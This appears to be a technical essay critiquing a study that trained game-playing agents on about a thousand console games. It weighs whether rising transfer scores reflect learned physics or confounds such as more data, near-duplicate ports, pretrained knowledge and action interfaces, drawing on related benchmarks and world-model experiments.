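
The ARC-AGI-3 results show that fast learning of unfamiliar rules is possible, but not that playing many games produced this ability. General-purpose models learn from huge amounts of text, code and images, and their developers may also have trained them on similar puzzle games. The results don't show whether a few hundred console games are enough to teach the ability to a smaller agent.

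### Rules that an agent could not have known

Prediction in these games starts so badly because expectations about gravity or momentum would be of almost no use. Of the 69 mechanics, 31 are direct effects of a key press or click, and 21 are counters, such as the shrinking bar. Only six depend on one object touching or reaching another, and only one object moves by its own rule. The state of an ARC-AGI-3 game changes only when the player acts, so nothing falls while the player waits, and no character keeps sliding after the player releases the key.

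The designers also meant each game to be new to the player. Suppose an agent knows that a key moves the character one to five cells in one of four directions, but doesn't know the distance or direction. With 20 equally likely possibilities, its first prediction is right 5% of the time, and after a single key press it's right every time. The agent's knowledge of how movement works is correct and very useful, yet its score before the first exposure is hardly better than WARC's 3.7%. A low $a_N(0)$ can therefore come from an agent with no relevant knowledge, or from one that knows how the game works but needs one observation to fill in a missing value.

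An agent has less to discover in an ordinary platform game than in ARC-AGI-3. The character falls down the screen in nearly all platform games, so an agent could use that knowledge in a new one before seeing a fall there. Bad first predictions in ARC-AGI-3 therefore don't rule out physical priors in games with continuous motion. WARC is also a small network trained on only 16 or 17 games, compared with hundreds in the thousand-game study.

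The exposures study comes closest to testing physical knowledge when something blocks a moving object. Once WARC had learned how an object moves in a new game, it tended to predict that the object would pass straight through the first wall it met. In these first collisions, WARC correctly predicted no change in only 58% of the cells that should have stayed the same. The frozen copy did so for 89%, mostly because it rarely predicted any movement. After five or more collisions, WARC did at least as well as the frozen copy. So WARC did not start the new game with a working expectation that solid things stop each other. But even an agent that knew all about solid objects would have had to see collisions to learn which patches of colour were solid.

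## Is it the number of games, the amount of data, or resemblance to the test games?

The three explanations disagree about what an agent learns from many games, but all of them assume that the number of games is what raises its scores. In the thousand-game study, other things changed along with that number, $N$, and some of them could produce a rising curve on their own. Zhang and colleagues controlled only part of the list:

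| What could affect the scores | As $N$ grew |
|---|---|
| Distinct games | rose from a few tens to several hundred |
| Mix of mechanisms, controllers and visual styles | stayed about the same |
| Pretrained model, network design, learning rates | stayed the same |
| Recorded human play | rose in proportion, at four minutes a game |
| Rare mechanics that occur at least once | almost certainly rose |
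| Chance of a close relative of a held-out game | rose, unless the researchers removed such relatives |
| Total number of training steps | unclear |

### More games also meant more data

At four minutes a game, 50 games provide 3.3 hours of recorded play and 500 games provide 33 hours. An agent with ten times as much footage might do better on new games even if all of it came from the same 50 games. The study doesn't test this by comparing 500 games at four minutes each with 50 games at 40 minutes each. Zhang and colleagues also report that scores rose with the number of interaction steps, so more practice may help even without more games.

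Training length also makes the rise hard to interpret. In the main experiments, the researchers trained the action code for 500,000 steps of 1,024 clips each, or 512 million clips in all. If they did the same at every $N$, each frame of a 50-game set started a clip about 700 times, compared with about 70 times for a 500-game set. A network that sees the same footage 700 times may memorise it and do badly on anything new, so part of the rise could come from larger sets being harder to memorise. If the number of steps grew with $N$ instead, the agents with more games also had more training.

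More data can improve play in new games, as Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Game2Player*, found when they trained vision-language models on recordings from 518 web games and tested them on 50 others. They varied the number of training examples rather than the number of games. The scores are the average progress towards each task's goal:

| Training examples | Model with 4 billion parameters | Model with 9 billion parameters |
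|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 16.2% |
| 100,000 | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| 1.56 million | 23.4% | 28.6% |

If the sample of 100,000 examples already covered most of the 518 games, the rise from the second row to the third came from more data rather than a greater variety of games.

Some of what the models learned was how to use the controls. In one held-out platform game, the character runs and jumps further the longer the player holds a direction key. The smaller model got 12.3% of the way through its task before training and 92.5% after it. The share of its key presses that specified how long to hold the key rose from 1% to 47%. Holding keys down is useful in many games, and an agent can learn to do it without knowing a particular game's gravity.

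Even so, data alone probably can't explain the whole curve, because variety tends to help when researchers test it separately from the amount of data. Onoda and colleagues' puzzle-game world models improved more with new games than with further recordings of old ones. *GameSmith* (2026) trained language models on 29 families of text games. Their average score on reasoning tests rose from 57.0 to 62.3 with the first 1,000 recorded plays, then stayed flat with more plays of the same games.

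The cleanest comparison between the amount and the variety of data comes from robotics. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) pretrained robot-control networks on 100 to 5,000 hours of first-person human video, using one series of training sets in which only the hours increased and another in which the range of tasks and scenes increased too. Success rose more steeply with added hours in the second series. The difference in slope between the two series was over twice as large in tests with unfamiliar scenes (4.73) as in standard tests (2.02).

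But a more varied training set is also more likely to include something that closely resembles the test.

### Ports and sequels

The thousand-game corpus has many games in more than one version. The study's supplement lists scores for about 200 games, including Space Harrier on the Master System and the NES, Twin Cobra on the Genesis and the NES, three Gradius games and three Thunder Force games. It also lists Aero Fighters and Sonic Wings, the American and Japanese releases of one Super Nintendo game. Of the 54 games listed as shooters, at least 20 have a port or another game from the same series among the other shooters.

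A *near-duplicate* is a training game that is a port, sequel or clone of a held-out game. A port often has the same level layouts, enemies and visual style as the original, so an agent trained on one version of Twin Cobra could do well in the other by repeating what worked before. Magne and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in some of their tests without fine-tuning, where NitroGen may have seen a game's fixed layouts during training.

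Zhang and colleagues kept the held-out games out of every stage of training, but they don't describe a rule for keeping ports of the same game, or games in the same series, on the same side of the split. They don't list the held-out games, so readers can't check whether related games were available for training. If they chose the 50 held-out games without regard to series, each relative of a held-out game had about a 95% chance of being among the other 950, from which they drew the training sets.

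Suppose a held-out game has $r$ relatives among those 950. The chance that a random training set of $N$ games includes at least one is

$$P(N) = 1 - \frac{\binom{950-r}{N}}{\binom{950}{N}},$$

where the fraction is the chance of missing all of them. For two relatives and $N = 50$, it is $(900 \times 899)/(950 \times 949) = 0.90$, which leaves a 10% chance of including one. Balancing the sets by mechanism and style changes this little, since each game still has about the same chance of getting in.

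| Training games | 1 relative | 2 relatives | 10 relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 10% | 42% |
| 100 | 11% | 20% | 67% |
| 200 | 21% | 38% | 91% |
| 500 | 53% | 78% | over 99% |

With one relative, the chance rises in a straight line. With two, the rise slows slightly, and with ten, most of it happens in the first 200 games. A mixture of these cases would give a curve that rises quickly and then more slowly, as in the study.

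To turn these chances into scores, suppose that 40% of the held-out games have two relatives each. Let an agent's utility be 0.5 in a game for which it has trained on a relative and 0.2 in any other. Its average utility then rises from 0.21 with 50 training games to 0.25 with 200 and 0.29 with 500, even though it learns no physics it could use in an unrelated game. It also doesn't need a habit that works widely, like the dark-strip shortcut that was right in 85% of games, because a habit copied from a port only has to work in that port's twin.

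As with the formula in the first section, the same numbers would also describe the chance that the training games include a rare mechanic, so we can't tell from the curve's shape whether relatives or mechanics helped. Zhang and colleagues could learn more from their existing results by plotting separate curves for held-out games with and without relatives.

Some evidence suggests that near-duplicates don't explain all of the gains. Jiang and colleagues also tested their models on GameWorld, another group's collection of 34 browser games, which shares no games with their training set. The larger model's progress there rose from 30.0% to 53.1%, a bigger gain than on their own held-out games. However, popular browser games have many clones, and a check for shared games may miss a clone with a different name.

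### More levels of the same game

Researchers have studied the effect of variety more carefully within single games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on each of the 16 Procgen games with sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Every agent practised for 200 million steps, which gave two million steps per level in the smallest sets and only 2,000 in the largest. Agents trained on small sets did well on their own levels and much worse on new ones. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Since total practice was the same for every agent, extra practice can't explain the improvement.

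Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, ran a similar experiment with Super Mario Bros. They gave the same total training to every agent, varied the number of computer-generated levels, and tested on 1,000 new ones. All agents earned rewards for making progress and finishing levels. The killer also earned rewards for defeating enemies, and the collector for picking up coins and power-ups. The table shows the share of new levels won:

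| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 20.2% |
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.0% | 82.3% | 75.1% |
| 50,000 | 64.8% | 68.0% | 85.5% |

These numbers are higher than the success rate per attempt, because a level counts as won if any of ten attempts succeeds. If all levels were equally hard, an agent that won one attempt in ten would win 65% of the levels on this measure, about as many as the best runner. The upward trend is still clear for the first three set sizes.

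When the number of training levels rose from 10,000 to 50,000, the runner barely improved and the killer got worse. Arimura and colleagues suggest that the killer needed more practice on each level, because fighting enemies is riskier than running past them, but that it met each level only a fifth as often when there were 50,000. Adding more variety can therefore hurt performance when the total amount of training is fixed. A curve like the one in the thousand-game study might not show this effect, because the amount of recorded play there grew with $N$.

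These experiments show that variety matters, but they test transfer to new levels, which is much easier than transfer to new games. A new Mario level changes only the layout, so a four-tile gap always looks the same and takes the same jump. An agent can learn which button to press for each picture without learning that the right button depends on gravity. Those pairings may no longer work in a new game.

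New levels from one generator may also closely resemble the training levels, especially when there are 50,000 training levels. Arimura and colleagues note that they varied the number of levels but did not measure how much the levels differed.

### Games generated to teach particular skills

If resemblance matters as much as number, a few dozen well-chosen games might be enough. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, had a coding agent write 41 small games on the platform Roblox. Each one went through these steps:

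1. The researchers specified a skill, the camera view, the controls, what counts as success, and ranges for properties such as speed, gravity and the width of gaps.
2. The coding agent wrote the game, along with a scripted player that reads positions and speeds directly from the program.
3. Automatic checks rejected the game if the scripted player won less than 95% of test rounds. They also rejected it if doing nothing, holding the forward key or pressing random keys won too often.
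4. The scripted player played many rounds with varied scenery, characters, camera angles and speeds, and the system kept the successful ones.

Many tasks came in pairs with the same scene but different instructions, such as shooting all the red targets or all the blue ones. A network therefore couldn't identify the task from the look of the scene alone.

The researchers trained a vision-language model with four billion parameters to imitate 123 hours of this play and 27 hours of scripted play in Minecraft. They then tested it, with no further training, on five games built with Unreal Engine 5 and on four maps of the shooter Doom. Neither engine had appeared in its game training. In the Unreal games, it averaged 0.640 out of a maximum of 1, while the best of the other models tested averaged 0.473.

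Liu and colleagues didn't vary the number of games as such. They did train smaller versions on every combination of three groups of Roblox games, for the same number of steps each, and tested them on one Unreal game per skill. In Monster Shoot the player fights, in Obstacle Run the player crosses obstacles, and in Last Stand the player has to dodge and survive:

| Training games | Monster Shoot | Obstacle Run | Last Stand |
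|---|---|---|---|
| Combat (5 games) | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Traversal (5) | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Dodging (3) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Combat and traversal (10) | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Combat and dodging (8) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Traversal and dodging (8) | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| All three (13) | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Random play | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

An agent did well only if its training included the group of games that matched the test game. Adding traversal games to combat and dodging games, which raised the total from eight to thirteen, cut the Last Stand score almost in half. Agents with traversal training kept running forward and fell sooner. This is *negative transfer*, worse performance on a new game because of what an agent learned from earlier ones. Traversal also left less room for dodging in the training data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because adding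 combat to dodging took up as much room without a similar drop in score.

The results don't fit well with the view that each additional game strengthens a general understanding of motion. Crossing gaps and dodging both involve falling and contact, yet practice at one did little to improve the other. A few results suggest wider benefits. For example, training on combat games seems to have improved obstacle running, from 0.22 to 0.37, perhaps through skills like steering and turning the camera, but with only ten episodes per game, the gain could easily be due to chance. The agent, like NitroGen, also sees only one frame at a time, which limits how much physics it could learn.

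The choice of training games, which the researchers based partly on a survey of tasks in public benchmarks, also contributed to the agent's success in new engines. Two of the Roblox games are Line Defense and Center Defense, and two of the four Doom maps are Defend Line and Defend Center. But resemblance didn't guarantee success. The agent scored 22.94 on Defend Line, compared with 15.24 for the best other agents without Doom training, but only 7.66 on Defend Center, where one of those agents scored 14.00.

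In *Player-1*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with only 16 artificial training environments, five of them about combat. They report that transfer to other games increased with the diversity of these environments. This reinforcement-learning stage did not include Minecraft, but it raised their smaller agent's success rate there from 12.5% to 52.3% on combat tasks, and only from 6.6% to 10.4% on gathering resources. Averaging over both kinds of task would make the improvement look general.

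### What the pretrained model already knew

Cobbe and colleagues' agents started from random weights and needed thousands of levels to play a single game well. Four minutes of footage from each of a few hundred games would be unlikely to teach an agent to play new ones unless it had already learned a lot. The policy in IPR had, because it started as Qwen3-VL-8B, whose training data may have included manuals, reviews and walkthroughs of old console games, including the held-out ones. Splitting the thousand games into training and test sets doesn't rule out this earlier exposure.

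In the smaller transfer test on 20 new games, the pretrained model reached about two thirds of the full IPR agent's utility before any reinforcement learning, but the test doesn't show how much of that came from having read about these games. Models that played from written instructions, such as GPT-5, could easily have recalled what they had read about a game, since the sample instructions begin with its name.

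What the pretrained model learned from text about the held-out games explains a high starting score more easily than a rising curve. Every agent on the curve started from the same pretrained model, so any such knowledge was available at $N = 50$ as well as at $N = 500$. If it added 0.1 to the utility score at every $N$, the whole curve would be 0.1 higher but just as steep.

That argument holds only if the agents could use the knowledge equally well at every $N$. An agent may know from a walkthrough that it should jump over the pit, but that helps little until it has learned which action code makes the character jump. With more training games, it might get better at acting on what it had already read, and the rise would then come partly from that earlier knowledge.

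Jiang and colleagues found something similar when they let their models reason in words before each action. Before training on games, this reasoning lowered progress on GameWorld by 0.4 points for the smaller model and raised it by 1.3 points for the larger one. After training, it raised progress by 14.6 and 19.2 points, respectively. But the training data included written notes and reasoning about games, so the models may have learned to reason better rather than to use what they already knew. IPR's imitation stage trained the model only to output action codes, so a jump that large is less likely in the thousand-game study.

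## Does success follow the physics of the new game?

Knowledge of physics can raise an agent's average score on held-out games, but so can extra training footage, held-out games that are ports of old titles, or a model pretrained on a lot of text. Knowledge of physics, however, should help more in some games than in others. An agent that has learned how things fall should do best in held-out games where things fall the same way, even if those games look unfamiliar. It should do worse where gravity is weaker, sideways or absent, unless it notices the change and adjusts.

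A held-out game has *matched physics* if its dominant physical mechanism is the one the agent trained on, and *mismatched physics* if it isn't. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of game in a separate part of the thousand-game study.

### Specialists in four kinds of physics

They sorted games by main mechanism into four groups: projectile motion, gravity, inertia (moving things keep moving) and impulse (sudden pushes, as in a collision). For each group, they trained a specialised world model on 20 games, then tested it on held-out games from all four groups. They also trained a control model on games of every kind.

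None of these models played anything. Each received a frame and an action and predicted the image features of the next frame. The score is the cosine similarity between the predicted features $\hat f$ and the actual features $f$:

$$\cos(\hat f, f) = \frac{\hat f \cdot f}{\|\hat f\|\,\|f\|}.$$

It is 1 if the two point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Trained on | Projectile games | Gravity games | Inertia games | Impulse games |
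|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Projectile | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Gravity | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Inertia | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Impulse | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The matched specialist beats all the others only on projectile games. On gravity and impulse games, the projectile specialist does just as well as the matched one. On inertia games, the projectile and impulse specialists both score 0.99, while the inertia specialist scores 0.92. These results support a weaker claim than Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that predictions are typically better when the physics matches, with inertia as a notable exception.

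The average is 0.963 for matched physics and 0.934 for mismatched physics. Most of that gap comes from two poor results, the gravity specialist on inertia games and the inertia specialist on projectile games. Without them, the mismatched average is 0.956. Of the 24 ways to assign the four specialists to the four groups of games, one each, the matching assignment has the second-highest average. If matching the physics made no difference, it would still rank in the top two one time in 12, so this is only weak evidence of an effect.

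The groups should overlap somewhat, because a thrown ball keeps its sideways speed, which is inertia, while gravity bends its path downwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that projectile and impulse training may already cover inertia. That would explain a tie on inertia games, but not why the inertia specialist loses to models trained on something else. Its 20 games may have been poorly chosen. The inputs may also contribute, since the supplement lists only one earlier frame, which rarely shows how fast anything is moving.

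High similarity is also easy to get. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so we can't tell how good the scores are without comparing them with those of a model that simply copies the last frame. In the puzzle games of Onoda and colleagues, copying got 98.8% of the cells right. Suppose the unchanging background accounts for 95% of the squared length of the features, and the rest changes completely between frames. Copying would then score 0.95, so the inertia specialist's 0.92 would be worse than copying, and its rivals' 0.99 would be a real improvement.

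The similarity scores also depend on the image encoder. In another test, Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor on top of different encoders. Similarity was 0.889 with an encoder pretrained on internet video and 0.989 with one trained from scratch on games. The wider experiment used an encoder trained on footage from 200 games. If the specialists shared that encoder, only their predictors were specialised, and the encoder's training footage may have included their test games.

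Zhang and colleagues take the result as a sign that PhysCode, their action code, captures reusable physical mechanisms. But according to the supplement, the specialists used actions that annotators had labelled with words such as "jump" and "shoot". The footage came from random button presses, so it probably rarely showed much beyond the start of a game.

Even a large advantage for matched physics would have been ambiguous, because games in this corpus with the same physics tend to share a genre. The supplement's examples of physical categories include "gravity-driven platformers" and "projectile shooters". A gravity specialist has therefore probably trained on many side-on levels with ledges and jumping characters, and the games with matched physics tend to look similar. A network that had learned only what platform games look like could also do better on them.

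### Unfamiliar looks and unfamiliar physics

In the supplement, Zhang and colleagues also analyzed each game label separately. They looked at how well a model transfers when its training and test games share no category of that label, for example when it trains on side-on games and is tested on games seen from above.

Training on different categories helped when games were grouped by camera view, causal mechanism or genre, but it often hurt when they were grouped by physical principle or difficulty of control. Zhang and colleagues think that varied layouts force a model to separate how a game works from how it looks, while strong expectations about physics clash with the new game's mechanics. They compare this clash to cognitive interference in people.

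This is better evidence for physical knowledge than the four specialists provide. A model that depended on camera view or genre should have performed worse when those changed, and a model without physical expectations would not have made errors based on them.

A model that keeps applying an expectation where it doesn't hold has learned something narrower than a mechanic. A player who knows that gravity differs between games watches the first jump and times the second accordingly. A model tied to its training games applies their usual fall rate to every character. It may still have the mechanic right and only the rate wrong.

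It is also unclear whether the unfamiliar physics did harm or just helped less. Suppose a model scores 0.2 with no training, 0.5 after training on matched physics and 0.35 after training on mismatched physics. The mismatched training helped less than the matched training, but it still raised the score by 0.15. Negative transfer in the strict sense requires a score below 0.2. Zhang and colleagues compare disjoint training with other training, which doesn't show whether the disjoint training did harm unless the comparison includes an untrained model.

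Two other results weaken the physical interpretation. A mismatch in difficulty of control hurt performance just as a mismatch in physics did, so a mismatch can hurt for reasons unrelated to gravity or contact. Training on other genres also helped while training on other physics hurt, which is odd if genres such as racing and platform games differ in physics too.

### Changing the physics of one game

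Experimenters can avoid many of these difficulties by altering a single game. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) did this with Angry Birds, in which the player slings birds at pigs. It combined eight kinds of change with five physical scenarios, such as rolling, falling and sliding, to make 40 types of altered task. Each had an unaltered counterpart with a different solution, and an agent could not solve an altered task without dealing with the change.

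Researchers tested 11 agents on sequences of normal tasks followed by altered ones. Some agents that were good at the normal tasks did significantly worse after the change, and those that could adapt typically did so more slowly than people. However, not all the changes were to physics, and these older agents had not trained on hundreds of different games. The results show that an agent can succeed under familiar rules and still fail to adjust to new ones, but they don't show how much training on a large collection of games would help.

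### Collisions that look the same

Noticing a change is harder when the new physics looks exactly like the old. Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, built a benchmark, TailWorld, in which a disc or ball runs into a movable pillar. The objects always look the same, but their relative mass and their bounciness vary. If a ball of mass $m_b$ and speed $v$ hits a stationary pillar of mass $m_p$ head-on, the speeds afterwards are

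$$v_b' = \frac{m_b - e\,m_p}{m_b+m_p}\,v, \qquad v_p' = \frac{(1+e)\,m_b}{m_b+m_p}\,v,$$

where $e$ is the bounciness, from 0 for no bounce to 1 for a perfect one. With $e = 1$ and equal masses, the ball stops and the pillar moves off at speed $v$. If the pillar is nine times as heavy, the ball bounces back at $0.8v$ and the pillar creeps forward at $0.2v$. Nothing before the collision distinguishes the two cases.

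Each test has three steps:

1. The model watches a demonstration of up to six seconds, which includes a collision.
2. It sees half a second of a new scene with the same physics but different positions and speeds. Nothing has collided yet.
3. It predicts where both objects will be over the next five seconds.

For every scene, Xiao and colleagues computed two futures from the same starting point, one using the rule in the demonstration and the other using a rule that was common in training. This let them check whether a wrong prediction resembled the future under the common rule or was just inaccurate.

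They also controlled how often each rule appeared in training. Rare rules always made up 5% of the examples, while common rules made up 5%, 20% or 80%. The expected number of rare-rule examples stayed the same, so any harm from the imbalance can't come from having fewer of them.

Xiao and colleagues show examples in which a model called MaNGO was given a collision under a rare rule and then predicted a path closer to the one the common rule would produce. These individual examples don't establish how often this happens, but they show that a model's learned physics can override the evidence it was just given. MaNGO was one of the better existing methods, with an average position error of 0.177 metres in the 2D scenes.

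Their own method, RIFT, halved that error to 0.090 metres. It predicts the next position $\hat x_{t+1}$ by repeating the last step of the motion and adding two corrections:

$$\hat x_{t+1} = x_t + (x_t - x_{t-1}) + B_t + R_t\,z .$$

The first two terms assume constant speed. A network computes $B_t$ and $R_t$ from the current situation, while the vector $z$ describes the physics and stays the same throughout a scene. RIFT infers $z$ from the demonstration. It compares the environments it trained on and chooses the environment $i$ with the lowest

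$$E_i - \tau \log n_i ,$$

where $E_i$ measures how poorly a rule close to that environment's explains the demonstration, $n_i$ is the number of times the environment occurred in training, and $\tau$ sets how much frequency counts. If one rule was 16 times as common as another and $\tau = 1$, the rare rule wins only if its $E$ is lower by at least $\log 16 = 2.77$. With $\tau = 0$, frequency doesn't matter at all.

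Favouring the common rule is sensible only when the demonstration is ambiguous. RIFT's errors fell substantially when the demonstration ran until 0.6 seconds after the first collision, and they were low at all three levels of imbalance when it ran for the full six seconds. In the 2D scenes, RIFT's predictions always shifted in the right direction when the researchers kept the starting point but swapped the demonstration.

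A collection of games can easily be as lopsided as TailWorld's training data. Suppose characters fall at a similar rate in 940 of 1,000 games, and float, sink slowly or fall upwards in the other 60, a ratio of about 16 to 1. A random set of 50 held-out games would have about three with unusual gravity. An agent that always expects the usual kind could seem to understand falling in the other 47, and its failure in those three would barely lower its average score.

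Adding games with the same mix would increase the number of unusual games, from about three in a set of 50 to 30 in a set of 500, but it wouldn't change the ratio. TailWorld doesn't show whether the increase would be enough, because it kept the number of rare examples fixed.

IPR would have little ability to correct its predictions during play, because neither its policy nor its world model has an obvious place to store information about gravity from a jump ten seconds earlier. Its results may therefore depend on how ordinary the physics of the held-out games was.

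### New combinations and new values

A new game can combine familiar mechanics in unfamiliar ways, or use physical values outside the range in the training games. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested both cases in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, using video generators, which generate the rest of a clip from its first frames. They trained the generators from scratch on simulated 2D clips, so no earlier training could explain the results.

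In the simplest clips, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed. A video model was given three frames, which is enough to work out the speed, and generated the other 29. The researchers measured the error in the ball's speed in the generated frames. For speeds and sizes within the training range, the error fell from 0.022 with a small network and 30,000 clips to 0.012 with a larger network and three million clips. The measurement itself had an error of 0.010, so the larger network's results were almost perfect.

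Outside the training range, the same network had an error of 0.427. More data didn't reliably help. A medium-sized network had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million. Colliding balls and balls falling under gravity gave similar results. Gravity was the same in all the falling clips, so the test covered new speeds and sizes but not new gravity.

Kang and colleagues think the generators imitate the closest training example instead of learning a rule. One generator, trained on fast balls moving in both directions, could make a slow ball reverse after the first frames to match a training clip. Another, trained only on red balls and blue squares, turned a red square into a ball. In pairwise tests of this kind, colour influenced which examples a generator followed more than size, speed or shape did.

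Results were much better for new combinations. The test scenes showed a red ball and four other objects falling and colliding. The four were chosen from eight types, which allows 70 combinations. With six of these in training, human judges found 67% of the clips of unfamiliar combinations physically implausible. With 60 in training, they found 10% implausible. The training set also grew from 600,000 to six million clips, so part of the gain may come from more data rather than more variety.

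If agents learn in a similar way, training on more games should help them with new combinations of familiar mechanics, but much less with unusually strong or weak gravity. Their average score on ordinary games could rise steadily without any improvement on unusual physics.

Newer video generators have much broader training, but they still have trouble following a chain of physical events. *Apple-π* (2026) found that video models generally did worse when several laws applied in turn than when a scene tested gravity, momentum or inertia alone. *Motion Without State* (2026) tested nine generators on photographs of tabletop set-ups. For eight of them, the moving object reached the tray named in the prompt in every video the researchers could track. But no generator got the order of contacts exactly right in more than one video out of six.

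### Accurate predictions without a general law

A model can predict motion almost perfectly in new settings without learning a law it can use for anything else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on simulated planetary orbits from ten million solar systems. In solar systems it had not seen, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

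The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which follows Newton's law of gravitation:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. To find the rule the transformer was following, they used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance. When a model was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law from its predictions every time.

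The test is somewhat unfair to the transformer. The force depends on the planet's mass, but a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so it would be hard to infer from positions alone. This doesn't explain formulas that leave out distance, however, because the transformer could work out distance from the positions.

An agent can have a physical prior, in the sense used here, without knowing Newton's law. If it correctly expects a fall in a new platform game, it has useful physical knowledge, even if it couldn't calculate the force. The orbit result matters more for games that use the same knowledge differently, such as a puzzle where the player controls the strength of gravity instead of the character.

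Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test. They fine-tune a model on many small, made-up tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the world, such as the position of the pieces on a board. If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the model's answer to input $x$ after training on task $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the true state behind that input, the test is based on two probabilities:

$$P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big), \qquad P\big(\hat m_D(x)\neq\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

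Two sequences of moves that lead to the same board should get the same answer, and sequences that lead to different boards should often get different answers.

They applied this test to networks trained on the moves of millions of games of Othello. The networks usually proposed legal moves, but the transformer was no better at treating identical boards alike than one that had never trained on Othello. It scored 0.703 with that training and 0.708 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Another type of network, Mamba, improved with the training from 0.303 to 0.682.

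When the researchers asked a Mamba network to reconstruct the Othello board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. It had tracked enough of the game to choose its next move. An agent trained on platform games could likewise learn which gaps to jump without learning how fast its character falls, and that would be enough until it played a game with different gravity. More complete knowledge did prove useful in Othello, where the networks that scored better on the test were also better at learning new facts about the board, such as which player had more pieces along the edge.

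## How much do appearance and controls carry?

An agent that gets better at finding the jump button, or at working out which parts of the picture are solid, will score higher on held-out games even if it has learned nothing more about physics.

The thousand-game study includes a separate test of the controls. Since interface aliasing can confuse a world model (A may jump in one game and attack in another), Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of describing the player's action to it:

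- Raw keys: twelve numbers, one for each button on the largest controller, set to 1 if the player presses it and 0 otherwise. Smaller controllers leave the spare places at 0.
- Language labels: annotators wrote down what every button does in every game, which gave 173 meanings such as "jump" and "move left". A fixed table for each game converts buttons into meanings.
- PhysCode, the learned action code, here with 256 symbols.

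Researchers recorded a million frames of random button pressing in each of 200 games and trained world models to predict the image features of the next frame.

Aliasing did less harm on the training games than one might expect. A single model for all 200 games reached a cosine similarity of 0.9894 with raw keys and 0.9919 with PhysCode, compared with 0.9939 for separate models that each learned one game. PhysCode therefore closed more than half of the gap between raw keys and separate models by that measure, but only 8% of it by squared error. Language labels did slightly worse than raw keys on both measures, although they remove most of the aliasing. Aliasing probably did little harm because the model also receives the picture, so it can identify the game and learn what the A key does there.

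In a held-out game, it can't rely on that. These are the results on ten of them:

| Description of the action | Cosine similarity (higher is better) | Squared error | Absolute (L1) error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw keys | 0.9784 | 0.0430 | 0.1153 |
| Language labels | 0.9790 | 0.0418 | 0.1132 |
| PhysCode | 0.9798 | 0.0403 | 0.1212 |
| "Pre-trained" | 0.9856 | 0.0230 | 0.0846 |

The gaps in PhysCode's transfer results are too small to support Zhang and colleagues' view that the results demonstrate "genuine physics grounding rather than interface memorization". PhysCode beats raw keys by 0.0014 in cosine similarity, while switching image encoders in another of their tests changed the similarity by 0.1, about seventy times as much. They used only ten games and give no figures for the spread between games or training runs, so the order of the three could be due to chance.

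A useful improvement can produce only a small gap in similarity, because most of the picture barely changes from one frame to the next. PhysCode reduced the squared error by 6% compared with raw keys but increased the absolute error by 5%, making it the worst of the three on that measure. Squared error gives large mistakes more weight, so PhysCode apparently made fewer large mistakes and more small ones. It may have predicted moving objects slightly better and the still background slightly worse, but we can't tell from the averages where the errors were.

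The last row of the table is hard to interpret because its model beats the other three, but the label doesn't make clear what it was pretrained on. If it was pretrained on the ten games, its result only shows how well a model can do on games it already knows. If it wasn't, training on the 200 games made predictions in new games worse, whichever interface the model used.

The three interfaces also didn't start with the same information. Language labels require a person to write down what the buttons do in the held-out game. PhysCode also draws on text descriptions, and its training on the whole corpus may have included the ten held-out games. Even a large and fair advantage over raw keys would show only that a symbol for "jump" is more useful than the letter A, not that the model predicts the character will come down again. Evidence of physical grounding must come from what PhysCode adds to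 the word "jump", such as how high the jump goes, and its advantage over language labels is only 0.0008.

### From codes back to buttons

IPR uses a *router* to turn its action codes into button presses, such as "hold right and press A". The supplement gives two accounts of how the router gets these translations. In the description of the agent, the router uses a separate lookup table for each game, learned from human play and short calibration episodes. In the description of the transfer test, the agent reuses the router from the training games without game-specific calibration.

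Suppose B jumps and A shoots in a held-out game. Under the first account, the table already contains this mapping when the agent starts to play. The result would then not be zero-shot in the sense used here, because part of the system was fitted to the new game, even though the networks' weights never changed. It could still be informative, because an agent that gets the right buttons from a table doesn't have to guess them from the usual layout. A rise in its score would have to come from something other than that guess.

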